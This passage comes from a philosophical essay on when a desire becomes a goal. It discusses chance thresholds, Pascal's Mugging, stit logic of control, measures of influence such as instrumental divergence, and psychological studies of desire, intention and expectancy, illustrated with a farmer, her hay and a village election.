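A fixed threshold also doesn't depend on what success would be worth. Suppose a survey costing £100 has a 1 per cent chance of finding a spring on the farmer's land that would be worth £1,000,000 to her. The expected benefit is £10,000, a hundred times the cost. With a threshold of 0.1, finding the spring can't be her goal, however much it would be worth. But finding water is the only reason to buy the survey, which counts against the reply that she could buy it without having that goal.

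Expected utility gives a better answer here, but a worse one when the chance is much smaller and the prize much larger. In Pascal's Mugging, which Kosonen (2022) discusses in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, a stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. He is almost certainly lying. But if there is no limit to how much utility a person can have, he can always promise enough that paying him has higher expected utility than refusing. *Expected Value Fanaticism* defines the general principle, fanaticism, as the claim that for any chance, however small, and any certain benefit, however good, there is some prize large enough that the small chance of it is better than the certain benefit.

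Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, responds that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who introduced the St. Petersburg game. In that game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2^n$ dollars if that takes $n$ tosses. Each value of $n$ adds $2^n \times 1/2^n$, or one dollar, to the expected winnings, so the expected winnings are infinite. If we ignore every result with a probability below one in a thousand, only the first nine results remain, and the game is worth nine dollars.

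### Which objections apply to goals?

Monton's proposal resembles a threshold for goals, but it covers everything that might happen, including accidents and other people's actions. Someone who follows it acts as if improbable things couldn't happen. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that such a person will refuse any bet on an improbable event, however good the terms. This objection doesn't apply to a threshold for goals. The farmer can decide that winning the lottery isn't a goal of hers and still keep a ticket she finds in the road. She can also insure her barn against a fire she thinks very unlikely.

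The grants show that Pruss's objection applies. One remedy, which Kosonen calls tail discounting, ranks the results from worst to best and ignores only the extremes. This works for Pruss's game, since most of its results lie in the middle. It helps the scientist less, because winning a particular grant isn't an extreme result. She needs a reason to count the grants together.

Kosonen also discusses money pumps, series of choices that each look reasonable but together guarantee a loss. She thinks one of them is a difficult challenge for anyone who ignores small probabilities. A similar case counts against a threshold for goals. Suppose the farmer has entered a ploughing match with a prize of £10,000. A draw gives her a 0.4 chance of a place in the final, where she would have a 0.2 chance of winning, so her overall chance is 0.08. If she ignores any prize with a chance below 0.1, she will pay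 £5 to swap her entry for a £50 voucher that is valid only if she is drawn. If she is drawn, her chance of the prize rises to 0.2, so she hands over the voucher and another £5 to get her place back. She is then where she would have been without the swaps, but £10 poorer. If she isn't drawn, she has lost £5. She could foresee this and refuse the first swap, but then she would be acting for the sake of a prize that she should ignore under her own rule.

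Other philosophers doubt that any rule avoids trouble. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every theory must be reckless, timid or inconsistent. A reckless theory recommends risking almost anything for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. A timid one sometimes recommends turning down a vastly better prize to avoid a minute drop in the chance of winning. An inconsistent one ranks A above B and B above C, but not A above C. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that precise versions of the discounting rule lead either to verdicts much like the fanatical ones or to circular preferences. Neither argument applies to a threshold that only sorts desires into goals and non-goals, because such a threshold doesn't rank anything. But an agent that first discards every option with a chance below 0.1 and then picks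 the best of the rest is timid, because it would give up any improvement in the prize to keep the chance from falling from 0.1 to 0.0999.

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2025) offers a way to refuse the mugger without a chance threshold. For all the person knows, keeping her money might bring some equally vast reward that nobody has mentioned, and such possibilities can balance the mugger's promise. If they do, her chance of a vast reward is the same whether or not she pays, so in the general schema paying gives her no control over whether she gets one. A control condition would then replace the threshold. Barrett, discussing infinite rewards, replies that it would be suspiciously convenient if such possibilities always balanced exactly.

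### Should the threshold depend on the stakes?

An obvious repair is to demand a better chance when trying is costly and a smaller one when success is valuable. Let $p_1$ be the chance of success if the agent tries, $p_0$ the chance if it doesn't, *v* the value of success and *c* the cost of trying. Trying is then worthwhile when:

$$p_1 - p_0 > \frac{c}{v}$$

For the survey, *c*/*v* is 100 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.0001, so a 1 per cent chance is more than enough. For the lottery ticket, *c*/*v* is 0.000002, so a chance of one in ten million is too small. If a grant application takes three days' work and the grant is worth three hundred days' work, *c*/*v* is 0.01, so a chance of 0.1 is more than enough.

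The inequality gives sensible answers, but it only rearranges the usual expected-utility comparison. It tests how much trying raises the chance of success, so it isn't really a condition on the chance itself. If a neighbour would almost certainly cover the hay anyway, a 0.9 chance of success is no reason for the farmer to do the work. The agent also has to estimate how good success would be and how burdensome trying would be before it can apply the test, so goals save much less effort than they were meant to.

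A threshold that varies with the stakes doesn't stop the mugger, because *c*/*v* approaches zero as his promises grow. If there were a limit to how valuable an outcome can be, the threshold could never fall below some minimum. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms for expected utility require such a limit. But if the limit is very high, the minimum is too low to give much protection.

The varying threshold faces a further difficulty if it is supposed to settle which goals a person *has*. Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week, checks the numbers and curses when he loses is surely trying to win. His chance is well below *c*/*v*, so he would be better off keeping his money. But that is a criticism of his goal, and it would make no sense if winning weren't his goal. A fixed threshold has the same problem. A designer may have good reasons to stop an artificial agent from adopting goals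 with a chance of success below 0.1, but people do adopt such goals, sometimes wisely. If the aim is to describe the goals people actually have, it is hard to justify requiring more than that they see some chance of success.

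## What counts as control?

Rain isn't a farmer's goal, even when it is likely, because she has no control over the weather. But "control" might mean having the ability to do something, having the opportunity to do it, being able to guarantee an outcome, or being able to change its probability.

### Voting, buying a ticket and asking for help

In KARO, whether a wish is implementable depends on both ability, which a person keeps from one situation to the next, and opportunity, which depends on her circumstances. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026), which examines what a person must be able to do before she can have a duty, also describes agency as a combination of ability and opportunity. But it lists control separately, as the power to decide whether the required outcome happens. A person can lack that power even when she is free to act.

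Suppose the farmer is one of 101 voters in a village election and wants Ann to win. She knows how to fill in a ballot, and the polling station is open, so she has the ability and the opportunity to vote, but she can't guarantee that Ann will win. If the other 100 people vote independently and are each equally likely to vote for either candidate, the chance that they split evenly is about 0.08. Ann's chance of winning is then 0.54 if the farmer votes for her and 0.46 if the farmer votes for her opponent.

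The farmer also has the ability and opportunity to buy a lottery ticket, and to ask her neighbour to move the hay. Suppose he will move it with probability 0.7 if she asks and 0.05 if she doesn't.

| What she wants | What she is able and free to do | Can she guarantee it? | Highest probability | Lowest probability | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann to win | Vote | No | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
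| The jackpot | Buy a ticket | No | 0.0000001 | 0 | 0.0000001 |
| Her neighbour to move the hay | Ask him | No | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

She would control all three outcomes, including the jackpot, if control only meant being able and free to do something relevant, but none of them if it meant being able to guarantee the outcome. Only the change in probability distinguishes asking a helpful neighbour from buying a ticket.

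### The logic of "seeing to it that"

The best-known formal account of control by guarantee is stit logic (short for "sees to it that"), which describes what agents do by what they make true. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces this approach to Anselm of Canterbury, who wrote around 1100 that to do anything is to make something so or not so. Belnap and Michael Perloff developed the modern theory in the late 1980s, and John Horty later added the version that fits decisions best.

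In the theory, as in Rao and Georgeff's logic, time is a tree that branches towards the future. A *history* is one complete path through the tree. The choices available to an agent at a moment divide the histories that pass through that moment into groups. The agent chooses one group and rules out the others, but she usually can't pick a single history.

A box can represent three o'clock this afternoon. In its left half, the farmer drives her tractor out to the hay, and in its right half, she stays indoors. Two lines rise from each half, one for each possible outcome. If she drives out, the tractor may or may not break down, and if she stays in, a neighbour may or may not move the hay with his own tractor.

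| Her choice | What else happens | Her tractor leaves the yard | Hay in by dark | Sun rises tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive out | The tractor keeps running | yes | yes | yes |
| Drive out | The tractor breaks down | yes | no | yes |
| Stay in | The neighbour moves the hay | no | yes | yes |
| Stay in | The neighbour doesn't | no | no | yes |

Horty's operator, the *deliberative stit*, has two conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) defines it, an agent *i* sees to it that *φ*, at moment *m* on history *h*, when:

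$$C_i^m(h) \subseteq [\varphi]_m \quad \text{and} \quad [\varphi]_m \neq H_m$$

$H_m$ is the set of all histories through *m*, $[\varphi]_m$ is the set of those on which *φ* is true, and $C_i^m(h)$ is the group of histories that the agent's choice leaves open. The positive condition is that *φ* is true on every history in that group, so the choice guarantees it. The negative condition is that *φ* is false on at least one history through *m*, so it could have failed.

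By driving out, the farmer sees to it that her tractor leaves the yard, because it leaves on both left-hand lines and on neither right-hand line. The sunrise meets the positive condition whatever she does, but not the negative one, because the sun rises on all four lines. An older operator, the Chellas stit, has only the positive condition, so under it the farmer sees to it that the sun rises. So does everyone else, even a sleeper, although Belnap treats sleepers as having only one "choice", which leaves every future open.

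Under the negative condition, agents also don't see to everything that follows from what they do. In Belnap's example, someone who bandages an injured man doesn't see to it that a man is injured. Bandaging an injured man implies that a man is injured, but that was already settled when she chose.

An agent can control an outcome without being able to guarantee its opposite. If the farmer shuts the gate, her cow is sure to stay in the field, and if she leaves it open, the cow may wander off. By shutting the gate she sees to it that the cow stays, even though she can't make it wander. Boutilier required that an agent be able to make a goal false whatever the other facts are, so for him the cow's staying would be only influenceable and couldn't be her goal.

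### Why a guarantee is too strict

Getting the hay in fails the positive condition because, on one of the two lines where the farmer drives out, the tractor breaks down and the hay stays in the field. There would still be such a line if the chance of success were 0.999. So if a goal had to be guaranteed, getting the hay in could never be a goal while anything might go wrong.

Long tasks are hard to guarantee even without bad luck. Belnap considers someone who runs a mile in ten minutes but could drop out at any point, so no single choice at the start guarantees that she will finish. He therefore lets a chain of choices count as seeing to the result. On this account, she has seen to the result once she finishes, but when she sets off, she has yet to make the later choices.

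Other people's actions raise a different difficulty. Belnap and Perloff's *In the realm of agents* starts from the fact that in their logic one agent can't see to it that another agent sees to something, though people often talk this way. If the neighbour has a real choice about moving the hay, he can still refuse after the farmer asks him, and if he can't refuse, he isn't the one who sees to it. Yet getting him to move the hay is a perfectly good goal for her. Aristotle avoids this difficulty because he counts what our friends do for us as in our power.

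*A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (2025) approaches help from the helper's side. One agent successfully assists another when the second tries to achieve something and the first ensures that if the second tries, she succeeds. A neighbour who mends the farmer's tractor while the farmer loads the trailer fits this definition. If the farmer just rings her neighbour and goes to bed, the definition applies only if ringing counts as trying to get the hay in.

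One obvious way to relax the guarantee is to attach a probability to it. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) defines an agent as able to do something with probability *p* if some strategy makes it happen with that probability, and calls this the most common case in everyday action. If the strategy is the best one available, *p* is what the general schema calls the outcome's best chance. By itself, however, this definition again counts an agent as able to make the sun rise, because the sun rises with probability 1 under every strategy.

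In *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic*, Broersen (2011) adds probabilities to stit. An agent in his logic can see to something "with a chance of at least *c*", where the chance comes from her beliefs about what other agents, including nature, are doing at the same time. Setting *c* to 1 gives the guarantee required by stit without probabilities, while at 0 every agent counts as seeing to everything.

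Broersen doesn't use a minimum chance to say what an agent is trying to do. He points out that a person can buy a lottery ticket in an attempt to win, however poor the odds. If any choice with some chance of an outcome counted as an attempt at it, buying the ticket would also be an attempt to lose. So he defines an attempt by comparison. If $S(a, X)$ is the chance that the agent thinks choice *a* gives outcome *X*, then choosing *a* is an attempt at *X* when:

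$$S(a,X) \geq S(b,X) \text{ for every choice } b, \text{ with } S(a,X) > S(b,X) \text{ for at least one}$$

The second part rules out the sunrise, since its chance is the same whatever the agent chooses. It also means that an agent can attempt *X* only if she believes she has more than zero control over it, in the schema's sense. Broersen's definition of an attempt therefore includes a control condition, with a minimum of 0 and no separate threshold.

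The requirement that the agent make the *best* available choice is harder to defend. A man who can afford two lottery tickets but buys one is still trying to win, though two would double his chance. The definition also ignores what the agent wants. If the quickest road to the vet is also the one most likely to wear out the farmer's tyres, then under the definition, driving along it is an attempt to wear them out.

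### Measuring influence by degree

Psychologists have measured influence by degree for decades. The usual measure is the probability of a reward *r* given an action *a*, minus its probability without that action:

$$\Delta P = P(r \mid a) - P(r \mid \neg a)$$

Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, reviews evidence that this difference affects how people and rodents act. She notes that the difference does not account for confounding factors, such as the bad evening skies that connect the farmer's empty clothes line with rain. Her main objection is that it does not separate how much an agent can change from how much the agent wants the results.

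Suppose someone can pull one of two levers. One gives food with a probability of 0.7, the other gives water with the same probability, and otherwise they give nothing. If she is as hungry as she is thirsty, the levers are equally valuable, and switching between them doesn't change her chance of a reward. But after a large dry meal she will want water, and then it matters a great deal that she can choose it, which she couldn't do if both levers gave food.

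Liljeholm's measure, *instrumental divergence*, therefore compares the whole range of results that each action might have, ignoring how good they are. If $T_1(o)$ and $T_2(o)$ are the probabilities of outcome *o* under two actions, and $T^*$ is the average of the two distributions, the divergence is:

$$ID = \frac{1}{2}\sum_o T_1(o)\log_2\frac{T_1(o)}{T^*(o)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_o T_2(o)\log_2\frac{T_2(o)}{T^*(o)}$$

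For the levers, the probabilities of food, nothing and water are (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0.7), with an average of (0.35, 0.3, 0.35). In the first sum, food contributes 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.35), which is 0.7. "Nothing" contributes 0 because its probability equals the average, and water contributes 0 because the first lever never gives it. The second sum is also 0.7, so the divergence is 0.7 bits. If both levers had the same probabilities, it would be 0. For the farmer, if each outcome is treated as a yes or no, the choice between covering the hay and leaving it gives a divergence of about 0.62 bits. The divergence for rain is 0 whatever she does.

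In *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, Mistry and Liljeholm (2016) used the same probabilities to test whether people like having this kind of control. Twenty-four students played imaginary slot machines that paid out coloured tokens. Before each round of six plays, they chose a "room" with two machines. In some rooms the two machines had identical odds, and in others their divergence was 0.7 bits. When the expected winnings were equal, the students chose the rooms with more control significantly more often than chance.

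One possible explanation was that the students liked seeing more colours. In a second experiment, a computer alternated between the machines in some rooms, which kept the variety but removed the choice. Mistry and Liljeholm concluded that control may be valuable for its own sake. Another explanation is that students picked rooms with control as a sensible precaution, because the tokens' values sometimes changed after they had picked a room. In rounds with equal expected winnings, however, they earned about the same in both kinds of room.

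Liljeholm proposes that divergence also marks a boundary of goal-directedness. If every available action has the same range of results, weighing them takes effort and can't change anything, so acting by reflex or at random might be better. This is a reason not to deliberate, which isn't quite the same as having no goal. The divergence also depends on which options are included. Two identical levers that give food have no divergence between them, but a hungry person who could also walk away still pulls one for the sake of food. If walking away is included as an option, the divergence is no longer 0.

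Divergence is less useful for deciding whether a *particular* outcome can be a goal. The levers have high divergence, but the chance of getting nothing is 0.3 whichever one she pulls, so she has no control over whether she gets nothing. Adding useless options can also lower divergence. Suppose the farmer can cover the hay with probability 0.9 by working at it, and has nine alternatives that each leave the probability at 0.05. If all actions have equal weight, the divergence is 0.62 bits with one of these alternatives and about 0.27 bits with all nine. Her control, measured as the highest probability minus the lowest, is 0.85 in both cases. That seems right, since the extra options don't make it harder to cover the hay.

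### What control implies about chance

In the general schema, control can never exceed the best chance, because the lowest probability is never below 0. A threshold *t* for chance therefore matters only if it is higher than the minimum *m* for control. Let *b* be the highest probability that any available action would give the outcome, and *w* the lowest, so that control is *b* − *w*. A higher threshold then excludes the outcomes that have enough control but too little chance:

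$$b - w > m \;\text{ and }\; b < t, \quad \text{so} \quad w < t - m$$

With *m* at 0.05 and *t* at 0.3, Ann's victory passes both tests. Suppose a scientist has a 0.1 chance of winning a grant if she applies, and no chance otherwise. Winning the grant passes the test for control but fails the one for chance. The last inequality implies that a threshold can only exclude outcomes that would also be fairly unlikely if the agent did the least helpful thing.

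A control condition can replace a chance condition whenever *t* is no higher than *m*, but not the other way round, since a sunrise meets every chance threshold even though no agent can affect it. This result depends on measuring control as the highest probability minus the lowest. If control were instead the highest probability divided by the lowest, a man who can double his chance of winning a lottery by buying a second ticket would have as much control as a patient who can raise her chance of recovery from 0.4 to 0.8, and no minimum level of control would imply any particular chance of success. An outcome that an agent can guarantee has a best chance of 1 and meets every chance threshold, so a definition based on the deliberative stit needs no chance condition.

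Chance and control must also be calculated from the same set of probabilities. If control were based on the facts and chance on the agent's beliefs, the definition would need both conditions, because a person may have complete control over something she thinks is impossible.

### Must control be real?

Suppose a man believes that dancing raises the chance of rain from 0.3 to 0.8, but the chance is actually 0.3 whether he dances or not. If goals require real control, rain isn't his goal, and we need another explanation for his dancing, such as that he enjoys it or wants to please his village. But if he would stop once he was convinced that the dance didn't work, or switch to another dance that he thought worked better, only the goal of rain explains what he does.

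Suppose a woman is in a room whose door is stiff but not locked. She can get out only by pushing it hard. She wants to leave, but she thinks the door is locked, so she sits down and reads. She in fact has complete control over whether she leaves. If actual control is what matters, leaving could be her goal, and it would be puzzling that she does nothing about it. If believed control is what matters, leaving is only a wish until somebody tells her the door isn't locked. That changes her belief but not the door, and she gets up and pushes.

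A person can be able to do something without knowing that she can. She can also know that some action would work without knowing which one. Suppose a woman has one try at a safe with 1,000 possible combinations. One of them will open it, so in stit ("seeing to it that") logic she has an action that guarantees success. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) calls this *causal* ability and contrasts it with *epistemic* ability, which involves knowledge. Horty and Pacuit proposed that an agent has epistemic ability when there is a type of action, such as dialling 417, that she knows guarantees the result. *Doing without action types* (2021) shows that a standard logic of knowledge and stit can give the same results without action types.

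However, requiring an agent to know of a guarantee is as strict as requiring the guarantee itself. The woman at the safe lacks epistemic ability, but she can reasonably dial a number and hope it works. Using her own probabilities, her control over opening the safe is 0.001, because any combination she tries has a 0.001 chance of opening it and not trying has no chance.

Real and believed control can also differ in the village election. Suppose the other 100 voters have already cast their ballots. The farmer has complete control over whether Ann wins if they split evenly, and none otherwise. She doesn't know which is the case, so her control of 0.08 is an average over the two, and she has to rely on that average when she decides whether to walk to the polling station.

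Broersen's logic allows for some mistakes about control. Agents can be wrong about how likely others are to do something, but not about what each combination of choices would lead to. In his example, someone tries to open a door, believing that nobody is on the other side, when another person is holding it shut. The logic can represent this attempt, but not the rain dancer's. If rain depends only on what nature does, the dancer must assign rain the same probability whether he dances or not, so the logic doesn't let him attempt to cause it. A logic that included him would have to let agents be wrong about what their own actions do.

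Believed control is therefore better for explaining and predicting behaviour, while real control is better for judging success. If it rains the day after the dance, the man gets what he wanted but didn't cause it, and over many dry summers dancing will get him no more rain than staying at home. Liljeholm cites a related point from the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby, that a false belief can be a person's reason for acting, but that an account of agency also has to include knowledge of what really causes what.

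Someone giving advice needs to know about both kinds of control. A friend who knows that the door isn't locked can say so, and one who knows that the dance doesn't work can suggest digging a well. Judging blame also requires knowing about both. If a man collapses in the corridor while the woman sits reading, she could have reached him by pushing the door, but whether she is to blame for not helping depends on why she thought it was locked and whether she ever tried the handle.

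## How do people turn desires into goals?

When someone tells the woman in the room that her door isn't locked, her desire to leave stays the same, but she gets out of her chair because of her new belief. In *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics*, the cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri set out which beliefs move a desire towards action and which stop it. Their model is an analysis of concepts, but psychologists have tested some of the same ideas by asking people what they want and intend, and by changing what people expect.

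### Four stages from desire to action

Castelfranchi and Paglieri use "goal" for any representation of a state of the world that could guide an agent towards bringing that state about. For them, a desire is therefore already a goal, an "active" one, and its status changes as it passes through four stages:

| Stage | Beliefs that help it pass | Beliefs that stop it | What it becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
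| Activation | Something calls for it | None | Active goal (a desire) |
| Evaluation | None needed | It is impossible, already so, or will come about by itself | Pursuable goal |
| Deliberation | It is valuable or urgent | It costs too much or conflicts with another goal | Chosen goal |
| Checking | Some action would achieve it | The agent lacks the skill or the conditions are wrong | Executive goal |

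Suppose the farmer sees dark clouds over her cut hay at noon, which makes her want the hay under cover. At the evaluation stage, she would drop the desire if she believed her barn had burned down, her son had already moved the hay, or her neighbour was certain to move it. She believes none of these, so getting the hay in is a pursuable goal.

She had also meant to go to town, but she has time for only one of the two. Castelfranchi and Paglieri call this an instrumental conflict, because the goals compete for the same resources. Goals can also conflict because they can't both be true, or because one makes the other unnecessary, as with moving the hay and covering it with tarpaulins. The shops will be open tomorrow, but rain could ruin the hay tonight, so she chooses the hay. She then checks that she can drive the tractor, that it has fuel, and that a few trips with the trailer would get the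 hay in. If the tank is empty, she can still intend to move the hay later, but she can't start now.

The model defines both kinds of intention in terms of goals and beliefs. If *p* is an outcome and *A* an action:

$$\text{future intention}(p) = \text{chosen}(p) \wedge \text{chosen}(A) \wedge \text{Bel}(A \text{ is a means to } p)$$

$$\text{present intention}(p) = \text{chosen}(p) \wedge \text{executive}(A) \wedge \text{Bel}(A \text{ is a means to } p)$$

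An intention always combines a result to achieve with an action to take, even if the agent hasn't settled the action's details. Bratman treats intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire, but Castelfranchi and Paglieri think it is built from the other two.

### What the evaluation stage lets through

A desire passes evaluation unless the agent has a belief that stops it. The farmer doesn't have to believe her barn is standing, as long as she doesn't believe it has burned down. This requirement is even weaker than having to believe that success is possible, because someone who has never considered her chances can still have a pursuable goal.

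The evaluation stage also lets through some desires that the agent can't influence. If the chance of rain is 0.3 whatever the farmer does, she doesn't believe that rain is impossible, already falling, or sure to come by itself, so rain is a pursuable goal. It could even become a chosen one, since it requires nothing from her and needn't conflict with anything else she wants. But she can't intend it, because she knows of no means to bring it about. The model therefore applies its control condition through the beliefs about means, after the stage that is supposed to remove hopeless desires. Castelfranchi and Paglieri could avoid this by also stopping any desire whose outcome the agent believes she can't affect, but that belief is different from believing that the outcome will come about by itself.

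In *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, Herzig and Lorini (2009) put a stricter condition on intentions. The agent must believe that nobody else, including nature, will bring about the outcome. The farmer therefore can't intend an eclipse that she expects. She also can't intend to move the hay if she has no idea whether her neighbour will move it first, because she doesn't believe that he won't. Castelfranchi and Paglieri's test would rule out that intention only if she were sure that he would.

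Castelfranchi and Paglieri list several doubts about their model. People may plan before they deliberate. The farmer, for example, may have to count the trailer loads before she can tell whether the job conflicts with going to town. The stages may also describe processes that run at the same time, and strong emotion might activate a goal without any belief.

### Motive and opportunity

Wassel and Thomason describe a different process in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*. Desires and perceived opportunities first produce *provisional goals*. The agent then looks for plans that would achieve these goals, and finally decides which plans to adopt as intentions. Costs and conflicts with other plans matter mainly at this last step, once there is a plan to assess.

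In the main example, a traveller unpacks in a hotel and finds that he has no toothpaste. He has a standing desire to brush his teeth at bedtime, and brushing requires toothpaste, so he acquires a desire for toothpaste too. He starts to plan, but the plan fails because he doesn't know where to find a drugstore and has no time to look for one. This failure gives him a new desire to know where one is. Later he happens to walk past a drugstore, which satisfies the new desire and revives the old plan, so he goes in and buys toothpaste.

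Under a rule with a fixed threshold, the traveller might lose his goal in the hotel and regain it in the street, but the rule would not explain why he noticed the drugstore at all. In Wassel and Thomason's account, the obstacle gives him something to look out for. A farmer whose tractor needs a new belt might also forget about it until she passes a shop that sells them. But if she wants rain, she has no such opportunity to notice as long as she knows of nothing that would bring it.

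Wassel and Thomason represent desires as ranked rules with exceptions. For example, hunger makes it desirable to eat soon, unless a stronger desire to lose weight overrides it. They acknowledge that these rules can't yet represent compromise. A dieter who wants cheesecake as much as she wants to keep to her diet might sensibly order a low-calorie dessert, but the rules allow only the cheesecake or the diet. They also doubt that people choose a career or a partner by noticing an opportunity to satisfy a desire.

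### How people use "want" and "intend"

Ordinary speakers distinguish desires from intentions. In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) collected about 400 newspaper and magazine sentences containing the verbs "want", "wish", "hope", "intend", "plan" or "decide". What people intended, planned or decided was about themselves in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for what they wanted, wished or hoped.

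Two coders, who couldn't see which verb the writer had used, also rated how controllable each desired or intended thing was on a scale from −2 to +2. The averages ranged from −0.28 ("wish") to 0.24 ("want") for desire verbs, and from 0.94 ("plan") to 1.46 ("decide") for intention verbs. People can want things that aren't actions, such as good weather, but a gap remained when Malle and Knobe compared only sentences about a person's own actions, with averages of 0.62 for desire verbs and 1.24 for intention verbs.

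They also gave students sentences with a missing verb. One group of 109 chose from five verbs, and another group of 206 chose from six, including "need". The results below group the verbs into two kinds:

| Situation in the sentence | Desire verb | Intention verb |
|---|---|---|
| A serious speaker, about someone else being back by midnight | 94% | 6% |
| A serious speaker, about being back by midnight herself | 18% | 82% |
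| Moving to Europe, having already given notice | 16% | 84% |
| Moving to Europe next year | 59% | 41% |
| Moving to Europe some day, a childhood dream | 85% | 15% |
| A teacher, speaking seriously, about returning papers tomorrow | 20% | 80% |
| The same teacher, unsure that it will work | 53% | 47% |

The first two rows support the idea that intention requires control, since they differ only in whose action the speaker is talking about. The last row bears on Grice's view that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. The teacher's doubt made the students much less likely to choose an intention verb, but nearly half still did. "Hope" was the most common single choice, at 43 per cent. Malle and Knobe had no direct data on how confident people must be to intend something, but they think it would be perplexing to intend something while being sure that one won't do it.

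The verb lists didn't include "aim", so the students never had to say whether someone could have a goal without an intention. Malle and Knobe think this happens. In their view, a woman who buys a ticket "with the intention of winning the jackpot" aims to win but doesn't literally intend to. Their results show how people describe one another, and the distinctions people share in language might not match any sharp difference in the mind.

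### Asking people about their own desires

In *The distinction between desires and intentions*, Perugini and Bagozzi (2004) expected desires to seem less performable than intentions, to be less closely connected to action and to cover a longer period. The answers of 188 participants fitted all three predictions. In a second study, with 249 participants, people thought that actions they both wanted and intended to do were more feasible than actions they only wanted to do, but only for actions within one week or four weeks, not within four months.

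One explanation is that people don't consider practical difficulties until an action is close. Shaw (2007), discussing shoppers who want to avoid clothes made in sweatshops, describes desire as a stage at which a person hasn't yet thought about how to act. Likewise, the farmer may intend in March to visit her sister in July without having thought about who would look after the cows. Another is that almost anything seems feasible when it is four months away. Under either explanation, the right threshold may depend on how far away the action is.

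The second study covered only actions, so it tested only how feasible an action must seem. It didn't compare actions, such as getting the hay in, with events, such as rain. Perceived control may also have several parts. Atakan and Bagozzi (2024), in *Reconceptualizing the desire‐intention relationship in the Model of Goal Directed Behavior*, separate out self-efficacy, a person's confidence in her own ability. A farmer can be sure that she is a good driver and still doubt that the ground will be dry enough to drive on.

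People's stated intentions predict their behaviour fairly well. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) gives an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour, which is higher than for attitudes or self-efficacy. Squaring this figure gives 0.28, so differences in intention account for a little over a quarter of the variation in behaviour. But a correlation doesn't show how much behaviour would change if the intention did. In 2006 Webb and Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. The average change was 0.66 standard deviations in intention but only 0.36 in behaviour.

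Desire also seems to affect behaviour after a person has formed an intention. Prestwich, Perugini and Hurling (2008), in *Goal desires moderate intention-behaviour relations*, followed fruit eating in a group of 119 people and alcohol drinking in groups of 123 and 96. Intentions predicted behaviour more reliably when people strongly desired the goal that the behaviour served. A desire therefore may not disappear when it turns into an intention. The farmer who has decided to move her hay still wants it dry, and might stop halfway if she didn't.

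### Does commitment depend on expecting success?

Psychologists call a belief about future success an *expectancy*, whether it concerns chance or control. *Can We Control Our Motivation?* (2023) distinguishes a student's belief that she can do the work for an exam from her belief that the work will lead to a good mark. In *Motivation*, Bargh, Gollwitzer and Oettingen also mention the belief that one's actions could somehow bring about an outcome, and the belief that the future will be bright in general. A farmer who is cheerful about the weather has only this last belief. An experiment that raises "expectancy" may therefore support a chance condition, a control condition or neither in particular.

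Gabriele Oettingen and colleagues tested when expectations affect commitment in *Self-Regulation of Goal Setting* (2001). Participants named a wish and rated how likely they were to achieve it. Some then imagined the wish coming true and contrasted it with the obstacles in their way. Others imagined only success or thought only about the obstacles. Those who contrasted the two became strongly committed if their expectations were high and held back if they were low. In the other groups, commitment depended little on expectations.

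One of these experiments used teachers' assessments as well as self-reports. Students training as computer programmers thought about doing well in mathematics, and two weeks later their teachers reported on their effort and gave them marks. Higher expectations of success went with more effort and better marks only in the group that had contrasted success with the obstacles. This suggests that a chance condition describes what people do when they compare a wish with the facts, and that they often don't make this comparison. Someone who spends the evening picturing a gold medal may feel committed to winning one without considering how likely she is to win.

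Gollwitzer (2018), in *The Goal Concept*, mentions this kind of contrasting as a possible way to strengthen commitment. Later meta-analyses have mostly tested whether it helps people change their behaviour. Cross and Sheffield (2019) found a small to moderate benefit for health behaviour. Wang, Wang and Gai (2021) combined 21 studies in which people also made if-then plans, and found an average benefit of about 0.34 standard deviations. These averages provide little evidence about the original finding that contrasting leads to less commitment in people who expect to fail.

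Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues argue more generally that a desire becomes a goal only if the person thinks it attainable. *A new perspective on the attitude-behavior relation* (Kruglanski, Baldner and colleagues, 2018) proposes that both the desire and its perceived attainability must exceed some threshold. A woman may want to be president of her country, but it becomes her goal only if she thinks she could be. Even then, she will act on it only when it matters more to her at that moment than her other goals and she has found a suitable way to pursue it.

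*The rocky road from attitudes to behaviors* (Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which students at an Italian university rated film genres and then chose between watching a thriller and solving maths problems. One group learned that choosing the film would give them a 70 per cent chance of seeing it and a 30 per cent chance of getting maths anyway. For another group, the chances were reversed. Choosing maths always led to maths. Students were most likely to choose the film if they had a 70 per cent chance of seeing it, liked thrillers a lot and had been quick to say so.

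This is a surprising result for expected utility theory. Choosing the film couldn't leave anyone who preferred it worse off, since the alternative was certain maths, so a 30 per cent chance should have been enough. If the lower chance put students off, it wasn't because trying had too great a downside. They may have required something like a minimum chance of success, or wanted to avoid disappointment.

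The experiment can't show whether chance or control made the difference. Students who chose the film had a 0.7 or 0.3 probability of seeing it, and those who didn't had none, so the best chance and the amount of control were always equal. To separate them, an experimenter could give students a 0.7 chance of seeing the film if they chose it and a 0.4 chance if they chose maths. Their best chance would be the same as in the 0.7 group, but their control would be only 0.3, as in the 0.3 group.

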